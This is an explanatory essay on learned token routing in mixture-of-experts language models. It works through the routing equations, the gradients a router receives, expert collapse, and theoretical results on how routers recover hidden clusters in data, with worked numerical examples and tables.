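# Learned token routing in mixture-of-experts models: how routers learn, what structure they find, and how they collapse

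## What a token router does and what it is asked to discover

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of input passes through only a few of them. The design has become standard in large language models, as Li, Rothermel and colleagues note in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026). Despite the name, an expert begins training as a feed-forward network with random weights, usually the same shape as the other experts, and in most models nobody assigns it a subject. A small component called the router picks the experts for each token (the unit of text a language model processes, usually a word or part of one). The router is trained along with the rest of the model, so researchers have to find out afterwards which tokens go to which expert.

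### Inside the layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it. Attention first mixes information from other tokens into the hidden state, then a feed-forward network processes each token's hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that feed-forward network with N of them, called experts, and adds a router, usually a matrix with one row per expert.

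Write h for the hidden state, w_i for the router's row for expert i, and E_i for the expert itself. The layer computes

$$s_i = w_i \cdot h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}, \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in K} p_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in K} g_i \, E_i(h).$$

The router gives each expert i a score s_i, which many papers call a logit. The softmax function turns the N scores into positive numbers p_i that add up to one. Top-k routing then selects the set K of the k experts with the highest scores. Dividing each selected expert's p_i by the sum of these values over K gives the routing weights g_i, which also add up to one. The layer's output y is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, weighted by g_i, and the model adds y to h before the next layer.

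Take four experts, top-2 routing, and a token whose router scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

| Expert | Router score | e^score | Softmax value | Chosen? | Routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.609 | yes | 0.731 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.224 | yes | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.136 | no | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.030 | no | 0 |

The exponentials sum to 12.124, and dividing each by that sum gives the softmax column. Experts 1 and 2 together hold 0.834 of the total, and dividing their shares by 0.834 gives the routing weights. If expert 1 returned the vector (1, 0) and expert 2 returned (0, 2), the output would be (0.731, 0.538). Experts 3 and 4 do not run, even though expert 3 scored only half a point below expert 2. When two scores are close, a tiny change can swap one expert for another and make the output jump. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer,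 Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) calls these discontinuities "theoretically scary" but reports no trouble from them in practice.

Papers write the rule in slightly different ways. Shazeer and colleagues set all but the top two scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives the same 0.731 and 0.269 because the weights depend only on the gap between those two scores. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), a paper on training methods, applies the softmax to all experts, keeps two and renormalizes, as in the table, with a small correction to the scores that helps spread tokens evenly across experts. In *GShard*, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) send the token to the second expert at random, with a probability of twice that expert's routing weight, here about 54%, reasoning that an expert with a very small weight is not worth running.

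An expert's load is the share of a batch's tokens that it receives, where a batch is the set of tokens the model processes together in one step. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and top-2 routing, the router makes 2,000 assignments, so if loads are even, each expert receives 500 tokens, or half the batch. *ExpertMuon-Compass* instead divides by the number of assignments, which makes an even load a quarter. Load doesn't depend on the routing weights. The token in the table counts once for expert 1 and once for expert 2, although expert 1 supplies almost three-quarters of the blend. Shazeer and colleagues also tracked the sum of each expert's routing weights over the batch, because one expert may receive a few tokens with large weights while another receives many with small ones.

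### Why the design is attractive

The computation per token depends on k and the size of one expert, while the number of parameters grows with N. A designer can therefore add experts to increase how much the model can store without much change in the computation per token. The router adds few parameters and little computation. In one of Shazeer and colleagues' models, the hidden state had 512 numbers and the layer had 256 experts of about a million parameters each, so the scoring matrix had 512 × 256 entries, about an eighth of the parameters in a single expert.

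Their main experiment held computation at about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word, ran four experts for each word, and varied how many experts there were to pick from. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. On a benchmark of news sentences, perplexity was 45.0 with four experts, all always on. It fell to 39.7 with 32 experts, 35.7 with 256 and 34.1 with 4,096, a drop of 24%, most of it by 256 experts. On a corpus of 100 billion words, perplexity kept falling up to 65,536 experts and then rose slightly at 131,072, which they suspected was due to too much sparsity.

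Those were recurrent networks, an older architecture. Li and colleagues have since trained more than 2,000 transformers with up to 6.6 billion parameters, and found that quality kept rising with total parameters at fixed computation, even when the layer held 128 times as many expert parameters as each token used. However, models with only 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models (models that use every parameter for every token) until the researchers gave them 20 and 5 times as much training data, respectively. For anyone interested in routers, I think the most useful part of the study is a control in which the researchers cut one feed-forward network into as many as eight pieces and kept all the pieces active.

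The models got worse, so the gain seems to come from the extra parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can beat a dense one even when its experts don't match any category a person would recognize.

Recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them per token, picking 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion, according to its model card. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that it routes to 16 of 896 experts. All of a model's parameters must still be in memory, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out.

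A router that picks 8 experts out of 128 has about 1.4 trillion combinations to choose from, and it chooses one for every token at every layer.

### Three ways to assign a token

A person can assign the experts. In *Beyond Distillation*, Kudugunta, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a baseline translation model that allocated 32 experts to translation tasks by a fixed scheme. They also built a hybrid, in which the router receives the task's name instead of the hidden state and learns which experts suit it. All tokens of a French-to-English sentence then go to the same experts, so a server that handles only that task can load only those experts. Both versions count as labelled routing, and both need someone to define the tasks first. Even translation tasks can sensibly be defined either by target language, which makes French-to-English and German-to-English the same task, or by language pair,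 which makes them different tasks. Kudugunta and colleagues tried both.

A fixed rule can route tokens without labels or learning. It might divide a token's vocabulary index by the number of experts and use the remainder to pick the expert, or assign each vocabulary entry to a random expert before training. The word "bank" then goes to the same expert whether the sentence is about rivers or money. *ST-MoE* (2022) mentions models by Stephen Roller and colleagues without learned routing, and calls for an extensive comparison of learned and random routing.

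The remaining option is to learn the assignment from the hidden state, as in the equations above. Attention has already mixed in the surrounding words, so such a router can in principle send the two kinds of "bank" to different experts. In practice, it may act more like a fixed rule. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the match between tokens and experts formed early in training and often did not depend on context.

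Learned routing can also work on units larger than tokens. Kudugunta and colleagues tested a router that averages the hidden states of a sentence and sends all its tokens to the same experts.

### What "without prior knowledge" means

Lepikhin and colleagues wrote that their model learned its routing "without any prior knowledge on task or language relatedness". This means the router gets no label for a token's language, topic or task. Nobody specifies which languages or tasks belong together either, for example that Spanish resembles Portuguese or that legal and medical text should share an expert. The router learns only from the error in the model's predictions.

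People choose the number of experts, the value of k, the mix of training data and how hard to push for even loads, and each choice constrains how the experts divide the work. The router can also get information about language from the text itself. In the translation data that Kudugunta and colleagues used, each source sentence starts with a marker for the target language, so the hidden states can carry the label even when the router isn't given it separately. Nowlan and Hinton found in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (1991) that the nature of the router's input strongly influenced how their system split up a vowel-recognition task.

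### From vowels to a hundred languages

Learned routing dates from 1991, when *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, addressed a problem with training one network on several tasks, in which the weight changes that help one task disturb the others. Separate networks avoid this if someone knows beforehand how to divide the cases, as an earlier system by Hampshire and Waibel required. Jacobs and colleagues had their system learn the division.

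Their test used recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, reduced to two acoustic measurements each. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, roughly those of "heed" and "hid" and of "had" and "hod". Each expert could draw only one straight boundary. Without any information about the pairs, some experts learned to tell apart the vowels of one pair and some those of the other, and the system needed about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network of similar size. But in every run, with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with weights of effectively zero. Two or three lines can solve this problem, so the other experts weren't needed, but the same outcome in a model with billions of parameters in its experts would waste most of those parameters.

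In the mixture-of-experts models of 1991, every expert ran on every input, so adding experts added computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used top-k selection to run only a few of thousands of experts on each input. In their English-to-French translation model, one expert handled "a" in phrases such as "plays a central", and another handled words for speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly". These are a few examples from 2,048 experts, so they show that narrow specialists existed but give little evidence of how common they were. In the same paper, the researchers trained a single model on twelve language pairs, and it beat a dense multilingual model on eleven of them.

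Lepikhin and colleagues applied this to translation from 100 languages into English, with up to 600 billion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer. Translation suited the method because languages with little data (some had tens of thousands of examples, against billions for the largest) gain from sharing parameters with others, while those with plenty lose quality when they must share too much. The ideal model would share some parameters across languages and keep others specific to a language. They argued that the number of possible arrangements grows too fast to search by hand, so they had the router learn the arrangement. Their largest model averaged 44.3 on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one, against 30.8 for separate models trained one language at a time and 36.9 for a single large dense model.

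That result was strong evidence for the value of scale, but a higher score does not show whether the router sent Japanese and French tokens to different experts. Researchers can easily check this after training, because they know the language of each sentence and can compare the router's assignments with it.

### What structure, and what goes wrong

One question about learned routing is what structure the router finds. Language is the obvious candidate, but the evidence for it conflicts. *ST-MoE* found no specialization by language in its multilingual model, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues found that several newer models have language-specific routing in the early and late layers and shared routing in between. The same question applies to topics and tasks, whose boundaries are less clear than those between languages.

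Without intervention, a router tends toward expert collapse, in which a few experts receive most of the tokens and the rest hardly train. Designers counter this by pushing the router to spread tokens more evenly, but a useful division of labor may be uneven. For example, if a model reads mostly English, experts that specialize in Bengali may reasonably receive fewer tokens. In *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) describes a tension between specialization, which may be uneven, and hardware, which runs inefficiently when some experts have far more work than others. Li adds that even loads do not necessarily mean the experts have specialized in anything useful.

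## How prediction errors teach a router

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token. The loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The optimizer moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The router's rows are parameters too, so the router learns which expert suits which token only from this gradient, apart from any load-balancing terms that designers add.

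### From the loss to a router score

The vector δ is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the layer's output y. Adding a small vector v to y changes the loss by about δ·v, which includes the effects of v through all the later layers. If δ·v is negative, v would reduce the loss.

Suppose the router has picked its set K of experts and the set stays as it is. Raising the score of expert j raises that expert's routing weight and lowers the weights of the other chosen experts:

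$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial s_j} = g_i\left(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j\right), \qquad i, j \in K,$$

where **1**[i=j] is 1 if i and j are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each change in weight by that expert's output and adding up gives the change in the layer's output:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = \sum_{i \in K} g_i\left(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - g_j\right) E_i(h) = g_j\left(E_j(h) - y\right).$$

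The chain rule then gives the gradient for the score, and for the router's row w_j:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\;\delta\cdot\left(E_j(h) - y\right) & j \in K \\ 0 & j \notin K \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\,h.$$

*Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, contains the same derivation. The formula compares each chosen expert's output with the blend the layer produced. If the expert's output would have been more useful to the later layers than the blend, the expert's score goes up.

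In the earlier example, experts 1 and 2 had routing weights of 0.731 and 0.269 and returned (1, 0) and (0, 2), which blended to (0.731, 0.538). If δ is (1, −1), slightly decreasing the first number or increasing the second would lower the loss. Then δ·E_1 is 1, δ·E_2 is −2 and δ·y is 0.193. The gradient for expert 1's score is 0.731 × (1 − 0.193) = 0.590, and for expert 2's it is 0.269 × (−2 − 0.193) = −0.590. With a step size of 0.1, the scores go from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.941 and 1.059, and expert 1's routing weight falls from 0.731 to 0.707.

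The two gradients cancel exactly, as they always do when the weights of the chosen experts add up to one. The error on a token can therefore raise one chosen expert's score relative to another's, but it cannot push down the scores of the whole set, even if the whole set was a bad choice. If both experts made the prediction worse, the score of the less harmful one would still rise.

### What the gradient leaves out

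Expert 3, whose score was only half a point below expert 2's, gets a gradient of zero. It might have returned exactly what the later layers needed, but the layer never ran it, so its output isn't part of the calculation. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) wrote in *Switch Transformers* that the router "receives no counterfactual information" about how another expert would have done. They compared the situation to a contextual bandit, a problem in which a gambler sees some clues, pulls one lever and learns only what that lever paid. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, call this the "counterfactual blind spot". When they ran rejected sets of experts on hard tokens, they often found one that did better than the router's choice.

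The router can still select expert 3 for this token later. The tokens that do reach expert 3 update both its weights and its router row, so its score may rise for hidden states similar to theirs. Expert 1's score may also fall below expert 3's. In both cases, the router would select expert 3 without any test of how well it handles this token.

The derivation loses information by holding K fixed. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a change in a score can affect the output by changing the weights of the chosen experts or by changing which experts the router chooses. Standard training ignores the second effect because it has no usable derivative, since tiny changes in the scores almost never alter the choice, and at a tie the output jumps.

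If the router picks its expert at random, using the softmax values as probabilities, the average loss varies smoothly with the router's scores. Its gradient then includes a term for the choice of expert, which standard training omits. *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (Liu, Gao and Chen, 2023) derives this term, but computing it exactly requires the model's loss under each expert in turn. The straight-through estimator, a popular shortcut, avoids the repeated losses but still needs every expert's output, so it loses the computational savings that justified the design. REINFORCE needs only the expert that ran, but its estimates are so noisy that it has worked poorly for these models. Liu and colleagues instead approximated the term by comparing the chosen expert with an output of zero. In their three pretraining comparisons, a top-1 model did worse than a dense one under standard training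 and better with the correction.

More recent methods choose sets of experts at random during training. *ProbMoE* computes each expert's exact probability of being in the set and uses the slope of that probability in place of the missing derivative. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) describes a gradient estimate that is correct on average and takes a single forward pass. All of these methods involve noise or approximation because running every expert to get the missing information would take too much computation.

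### Why a single expert teaches the router nothing

With top-1 routing, the chosen expert's router row gets no gradient either. The expert's renormalized weight is p_1/p_1 = 1 whatever the scores are, so y equals E_1(h) and the difference E_1(h) − y in the formula is zero. Every router row gets a zero gradient from every token, so the loss never changes the router.

Shazeer and colleagues avoided this by choosing more than one expert, which gives the chosen experts' weights nonzero derivatives. Their scheme, noisy top-k, also adds random noise to the scores before ranking them:

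$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i + \epsilon_i \ln\left(1 + e^{v_i \cdot h}\right),$$

where ε_i is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and v_i is a row of a second learned matrix, which sets how much noise each expert gets for each token. The router then chooses and weights experts from the noisy scores as before. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the other experts happen to draw none, expert 3 in the example beats expert 2 about 31% of the time. When that happens, the router finds out how expert 3 compares with expert 1.

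Shazeer and colleagues added the noise for load balancing, and the exploration was a side benefit. The number of tokens an expert receives changes in jumps, which training can't act on directly. With random noise, the probability that an expert is selected varies smoothly, so training can adjust it. Noise alone would not let prediction errors train a top-1 router, because the selected expert's weight would still be 1.

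Fedus and colleagues found a way to train with one expert. Their model, the Switch Transformer, leaves out the renormalization and multiplies the chosen expert's output by its full softmax value, so that y = p_c E_c(h), where c is the chosen expert. The softmax value depends on all N scores, and so every one of them gets a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = p_c\left(\mathbf{1}[j=c] - p_j\right)\,\delta \cdot E_c(h).$$

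The table shows what the example token sends to each score under the three rules.

| Expert | Top-2, renormalized | Top-1, renormalized | Top-1, full softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.238 |
| 2 | −0.590 | 0 | −0.137 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.083 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.018 |

In the last column, expert 1's output raised the loss, so its score goes down and the others go up. These increases don't reflect how well experts 2, 3 and 4 would have done, since none of them ran. Expert 2 gets the largest increase because it already had the second-highest score. The only quantity from the experts in the formula is δ·E_c(h), which in effect compares the chosen expert with doing nothing. If the chosen expert's output lowers the loss at all, its score rises, even if another expert would have lowered the loss more. The same holds for top-k models that skip the renormalization. Whether a rejected expert's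 row gets a gradient of exactly zero therefore depends on the weighting rule, but under both rules the expert's output doesn't affect that gradient.

This limited signal was enough to train good models. Fedus and colleagues compared top-1 and top-2 models with 128 experts after 100,000 steps on negative log perplexity, where higher is better. The top-1 models scored between −1.561 and −1.553, depending on how much spare room each expert had for extra tokens, and the top-2 models scored between −1.572 and −1.547. Fedus and colleagues report that Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that a router needs at least two experts to compare, and this result counts against that conjecture.

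They also tested whether the router would benefit from exploring. Always taking the top expert scored −1.471, and slightly jittering the router's input scored about the same, at −1.468. Drawing the expert at random according to the softmax probabilities scored −1.570, clearly worse. Random draws try experts the router would otherwise reject, but they also send many tokens to experts that suit them badly.

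### The router and its expert learn from the same tokens

The gradient for a router row is a number times h, the token's hidden state. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, noticed that the expert's own input weights get a gradient of the same form. In recent models, an expert has two input matrices, called gate and up. It multiplies the hidden state by each, passes the gate result through a smooth function, multiplies the two results together number by number, and uses a third matrix to turn the product into its output. Each row u of an input matrix enters the calculation only through the dot product u·h, so the chain rule gives

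$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (\text{a number}) \times h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (\text{another number}) \times h.$$

With plain gradient descent, both rows therefore end up as their starting values plus a weighted sum of hidden states. Any row that multiplies h learns this way, including those in an ordinary dense network. In a mixture-of-experts layer, however, both sums run over the same tokens, namely the ones that the router sent to expert i. (A load-balancing loss disturbs this, because it sends every router row a gradient from every token.)

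This does not prove that the two rows line up. The numbers multiplying h differ, and two sums of the same vectors with different weights, some of them negative, can point in quite different directions. Ahrac and colleagues add that AdamW, a standard optimizer, rescales each coordinate separately, which turns the updates away from h. They present the shared history as a reason to expect a router row to match its expert, and they then looked for such a match in trained models.

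The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. They gave each model the titles of the same 1,000 English Wikipedia articles and looked at the last token of each title. For every expert the router chose, they compared the router score with the size of the vectors that the expert's gate and up matrices produced. The expert doesn't use the router score to compute these vectors. In all three models, higher scores generally went with larger vectors.

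A stricter test compared the chosen and rejected experts on the same tokens and gave less uniform results. The numbers below are average differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the chosen experts responded more strongly.

| Model | Gate difference | Layers with positive gate difference | Up difference | Layers with positive up difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
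| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

Only OLMoE fits the prediction throughout. In each of the larger models, one matrix shows the effect and the other shows essentially none. The derivation applies equally to both matrices, so it does not explain this difference.

The timing fits a little awkwardly with the idea that shared history builds up the match, since one would then expect the match to hold steady or grow. In OLMoE, the correlation between scores and responses was already there at 5,000 training steps, the earliest checkpoint measured. It declined after 20,000 steps but stayed positive up to the last checkpoint, at 1.22 million. A smaller model trained for the same study showed a similar early rise and partial fall. In that model, however, the correlation stayed higher for matched pairs than when the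 router rows were shuffled among experts, so it does not come merely from some tokens producing large numbers everywhere.

Correlations can't show whether an expert uses the direction of its router row. To test this, Ahrac and colleagues modified OLMoE one layer at a time. They let the router choose experts and weights as usual, then removed the component along each chosen expert's router row from that expert's input. As controls, they removed components along 32 other directions, built from the same expert's input weights and orthogonal to the router row. They measured the loss on about 90,000 predictions.

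In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control did. The largest ratio was in layer 12, where the loss rose by 0.089, compared with 0.0016 for the median control. The exception was layer 13, where removing the router direction slightly improved the predictions and every control gave a higher loss.

The ratios make the effects look larger than they are. In half the layers the loss rose by less than 0.01, or about 1% in perplexity, and removing the router direction did more damage than removing any control direction only in layer 14. It ranked among the five most damaging of the 33 directions in 14 layers, and that ranking is a better summary of its importance than the ratio to the median. The router also picks experts whose rows line up with the hidden state, so the component along that row is probably larger than most, and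 removing it would do more damage even if the expert had no special use for that direction. The experiment does show that the expert usually relies on what the router selects for, and a router that only averages the hidden states sent to each expert came close to a learned one in the paper's tests.

### Similar hidden states get similar experts

Whatever the router learns, its form limits what it can do. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, so two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores:

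$$\lVert W h_a - W h_b \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert h_a - h_b \rVert,$$

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This bound is loose, because W may stretch most in directions where real hidden states hardly differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, tightened it by using the r directions that dominate the hidden states in a sample of text. With Π for the projection onto those directions,

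$$\lVert W h_a - W h_b \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(h_a - h_b) \rVert + \lVert W(I-\Pi)(h_a - h_b) \rVert.$$

When those few directions capture most of the variation, the last term is small, so the distance between two tokens along those directions limits how far apart their scores can be.

Tokens with similar scores can still get different experts when the router is close to a tie. In the four-expert example, the last expert chosen scores 0.5 higher than the first rejected, so any token whose score vector lies within 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, of the example's gets the same two experts. With 128 experts, such gaps are usually narrower, so tokens with similar scores may share most but not all of their experts.

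Wang and colleagues checked the bound on the middle layers of five models, comparing every pair of tokens in 16 passages of web text. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores. Pairs with very different hidden states sometimes had different scores and sometimes similar ones, so the plotted points formed a triangle. Similar scores therefore don't imply similar hidden states, because some differences between hidden states don't affect the scores. The router in Ahrac and colleagues' model, for example, maps a hidden state of 1,024 numbers to 64 scores, so at least 960 independent directions in the hidden state have no effect on any score, and two tokens can differ along them by any amount. Adding the same amount to every score also leaves the routing unchanged, since top-k and softmax depend only on differences between scores.

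Wang and colleagues conclude that specialization comes from how the model arranges its hidden states, not from the routing mechanism. In their account, mathematical text and news stories reach different experts because earlier layers have given them different hidden states. They found that when one passage came from a mathematical dataset and the other from a general web dataset, their hidden states were less similar than those of two passages from the same dataset. Passages with less similar hidden states also tended to use less similar sets of experts. Context affects routing through hidden states too. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent the word "apple" to much the same experts in an everyday sentence and a programming one, but later layers sent it to increasingly different experts.

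I think they are right about where to look, but the bound doesn't fully support their conclusion. They say that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the triangle shows only that they are sufficient. More importantly, the bound holds for any matrix W, even a random, untrained one, so it can't distinguish a router that has learned a useful division of the space from one that divides it arbitrarily. Another of their tests gives better evidence of learning. When they shuffled or reversed the words of a passage, the routers' highest softmax values fell, so a trained router evidently fits the hidden states of ordinary text better than those of scrambled text.

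The hidden states are not independent of the router either. Backpropagation continues through the scores into h, and the part that arrives this way is

$$\sum_{j \in K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}\, w_j,$$

which in the worked example is 0.590 (w_1 − w_2). The step against this gradient moves the hidden state away from expert 1's router row and toward expert 2's. Earlier layers thus learn to produce hidden states that the router will send to the more useful of the experts it tried. Specialization can start as a difference between hidden states and grow because the layers below, the router and the experts all adjust to it. Whether the result matches groups that really exist in the data, such as languages or topics, depends on how clearly those groups show up in the hidden states to begin with.

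## When a router can find hidden groups in its data

Real text has no agreed list of groups, apart from easy cases such as languages, so it's hard to tell whether a router has found the right ones. Theorists get around this by generating data in which the inputs fall into hidden groups, called clusters, each with its own rule for turning an input into an output. They then train a mixture-of-experts model without telling it which cluster an input comes from. The model recovers the clusters if its router sends each cluster's inputs to experts that have learned that cluster's rule.

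### Why one expert fails

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, built a classification task from inputs made of several short vectors, called patches. One patch, c_k, marks the cluster. Another holds the cluster's own signal v_k, with a plus or minus sign that matches the label. A distractor patch holds another cluster's signal with a random sign, and the remaining patches are noise. A solver has to read the marker to know which signal counts. Here are four equally likely inputs from a task with two clusters:

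| Marker | Signal patches | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| c_1 | +v_1, −v_2 | + |
| c_1 | −v_1, +v_2 | − |
| c_2 | −v_1, +v_2 | + |
| c_2 | +v_1, −v_2 | − |

Each expert is a small convolutional network that scores every patch separately and adds up the scores. It predicts "+" if the total is positive. The top and bottom rows have the same signal patches, so an expert that gets both right must score c_1 higher than c_2. The two middle rows require the reverse. Any single expert therefore gets at least one of the four rows wrong. Inputs whose distractor has the opposite sign to the label make up half the data, so the error rate is at least one in eight, however large the expert is. The proof assumes that signals and distractors have the same range of strengths.

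This limit applies only to networks that score patches separately. A single network that processed the marker and the signal together could solve the task. Attention in a transformer combines tokens in a similar way. The theorem shows that a mixture can beat any one of its own experts, which is a weaker claim than beating every dense network.

In the mixture, the router's weights start at zero, and it adds random noise to its scores and picks one expert per input. Chen and colleagues proved that gradient descent brings the test error close to zero if there are somewhat more experts than clusters (on the order of K log K for K clusters, times a very slowly growing factor). Every cluster ends up with at least one expert that is almost always right on its inputs, and the router sends almost every input to an expert that is good on its cluster. The proof requires every expert's update to have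 the same length, because otherwise experts that received more inputs would train faster and attract still more. It also requires the experts to be nonlinear, and the researchers' experiments support this requirement.

One experiment trained models on four clusters in which signals and distractors were equally strong. A single nonlinear expert reached 72.7% accuracy, and one with four times as many filters did worse. A mixture of eight nonlinear experts reached 99.99%. The experiment also measured how mixed each expert's inputs were, on a scale from 0 (one cluster per expert) to 1.386 (an even mix of all four). The eight nonlinear experts scored 0.008. Eight linear experts scored 1.160, so they hardly separated the clusters, but they still reached 95.9% accuracy. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a router has found the groups.

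In one run with perfect accuracy, four of the eight nonlinear experts each received a whole cluster and the other four received nothing.

### A small lead in a two-cluster example

Why nonlinearity matters is easier to see with numbers. Take two clusters, A and B, and two experts. Write a for the alignment between an expert and a cluster's rule, which is near 0 for random weights and 1 for a perfect match. Write r for the alignment between the expert's router row and the direction that marks the cluster. Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, derived how these grow near the start of training, for experts whose output depends on the cube of their input:

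$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto a^2, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} \propto a^3.$$

Both rates depend on a, so the router learns only as fast as the expert gives it something to go on. With both constants set to 1 and r starting at 0, the solutions are

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1/a_0 - t}, \qquad r(t) = \frac{a(t)^2 - a_0^2}{2}.$$

Suppose that by chance expert 1 starts with an alignment of 0.05 with A and 0.04 with B, and expert 2 has the reverse. At first, both experts train on both clusters.

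| Time | Expert with its better cluster | Expert with its other cluster | Router row with better cluster | Router row with other cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| 18 | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.124 | 0.009 |

A 25% lead has grown to a ratio of 3.5 to 1 in the experts and 13 to 1 in the router. If the router now starts routing selectively, it sends A to expert 1 and B to expert 2. Each expert then trains on its own cluster and stops learning the other cluster's rule.

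The leading alignment gets further ahead when both start lower. If the alignments start at 0.005 and 0.004, the trailing one has reached only 0.019 when the leading one gets to 0.5. Random alignments shrink as the number of dimensions grows, which is one reason these proofs assume many dimensions. Linear experts don't amplify a lead this way. The gradient of w·x with respect to w is x regardless of w, so early in training every expert gets the same update, and a lead of 0.01 stays 0.01. The router then has almost no way to tell the experts apart, which fits what Chen and colleagues saw.

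The example also relies on luck. If each expert is equally likely to lead on A or on B, two experts will favor the same cluster half the time, leaving the other without a specialist. With eight experts, the chance that one cluster has no specialist is below 1%. The K log K in the theorems comes from this kind of calculation. (If one expert leads on both clusters, the same growth can start a collapse.)

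### Kawata's four stages

In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) studied a task with a numerical output. Each input x is a vector of d random numbers, shifted in a direction v_c that marks its cluster c. The output is

$$y = f_c(w_c \cdot x) + s_c\, g(w_g \cdot x) + \text{noise}.$$

Here f_c is the cluster's own rule, which depends on x only through the direction w_c. All clusters share the rule g, but each multiplies it by its own number s_c, and the s_c sum to zero. With two clusters, one adds g and the other subtracts it, so when a single network learns from both, their pushes toward w_g cancel. Kawata and colleagues proved, for an example of this kind, that no neuron in the network's first layer ever aligns with w_g much better than chance. The proof depends on this cancellation, and g would be much easier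 to find if all clusters added it.

The mixture can learn the task, in a carefully arranged sequence:

1. **Chance alignment.** Every neuron starts in a random direction. Each expert belongs, in the analysis, to the cluster whose w_c its best neuron happens to match most closely. With enough experts, again on the order of C log C for C clusters, every cluster has at least one with a probability of 99.9%.
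2. **Exploration.** The router's weights stay at zero while the experts train. The leading neuron in each expert reaches a substantial alignment with its w_c, and the others stay near chance. No expert has found w_g yet.
3. **Router learning.** The experts' weights stay fixed and the router takes a single gradient step on a batch of about d examples. For each cluster, at least one of its experts now has a positive score, and all experts belonging to other clusters have negative scores.
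4. **Expert learning.** The algorithm gives the experts new random weights and keeps the router. Every expert with a score of at least zero now runs, because a fixed k could send an input to some other cluster's experts. Each expert trains on one cluster, so g no longer cancels, and it learns both rules. A last step fits the experts' output weights.

The restart erases everything the experts learned, but the router keeps the division it learned from them. Kawata and colleagues say the restart isn't strictly necessary, but that it keeps what an expert learned early about w_c from interfering with learning w_g. In their simulation with two clusters, eight experts and 200 dimensions, the alignments developed in the predicted order. The simulation used 3.5 million exploration steps, 300 router steps and 10 million expert steps, whereas the theorem needs only one router step.

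### Training the router and experts together

Real models update the router and the experts at the same time. Liao and Kyrillidis analyzed this case with a student model trained to imitate a "teacher" mixture with m experts. If the student has at least on the order of m log m experts, exactly one of them comes to match each teacher expert, one after another, and pruning can then remove the rest. The inputs form a single cloud without clusters, so clear gaps in the data are not always necessary. The analysis instead assumes that the teacher's directions are all perpendicular, that there are far more dimensions than experts, and that the router runs every expert on every input.

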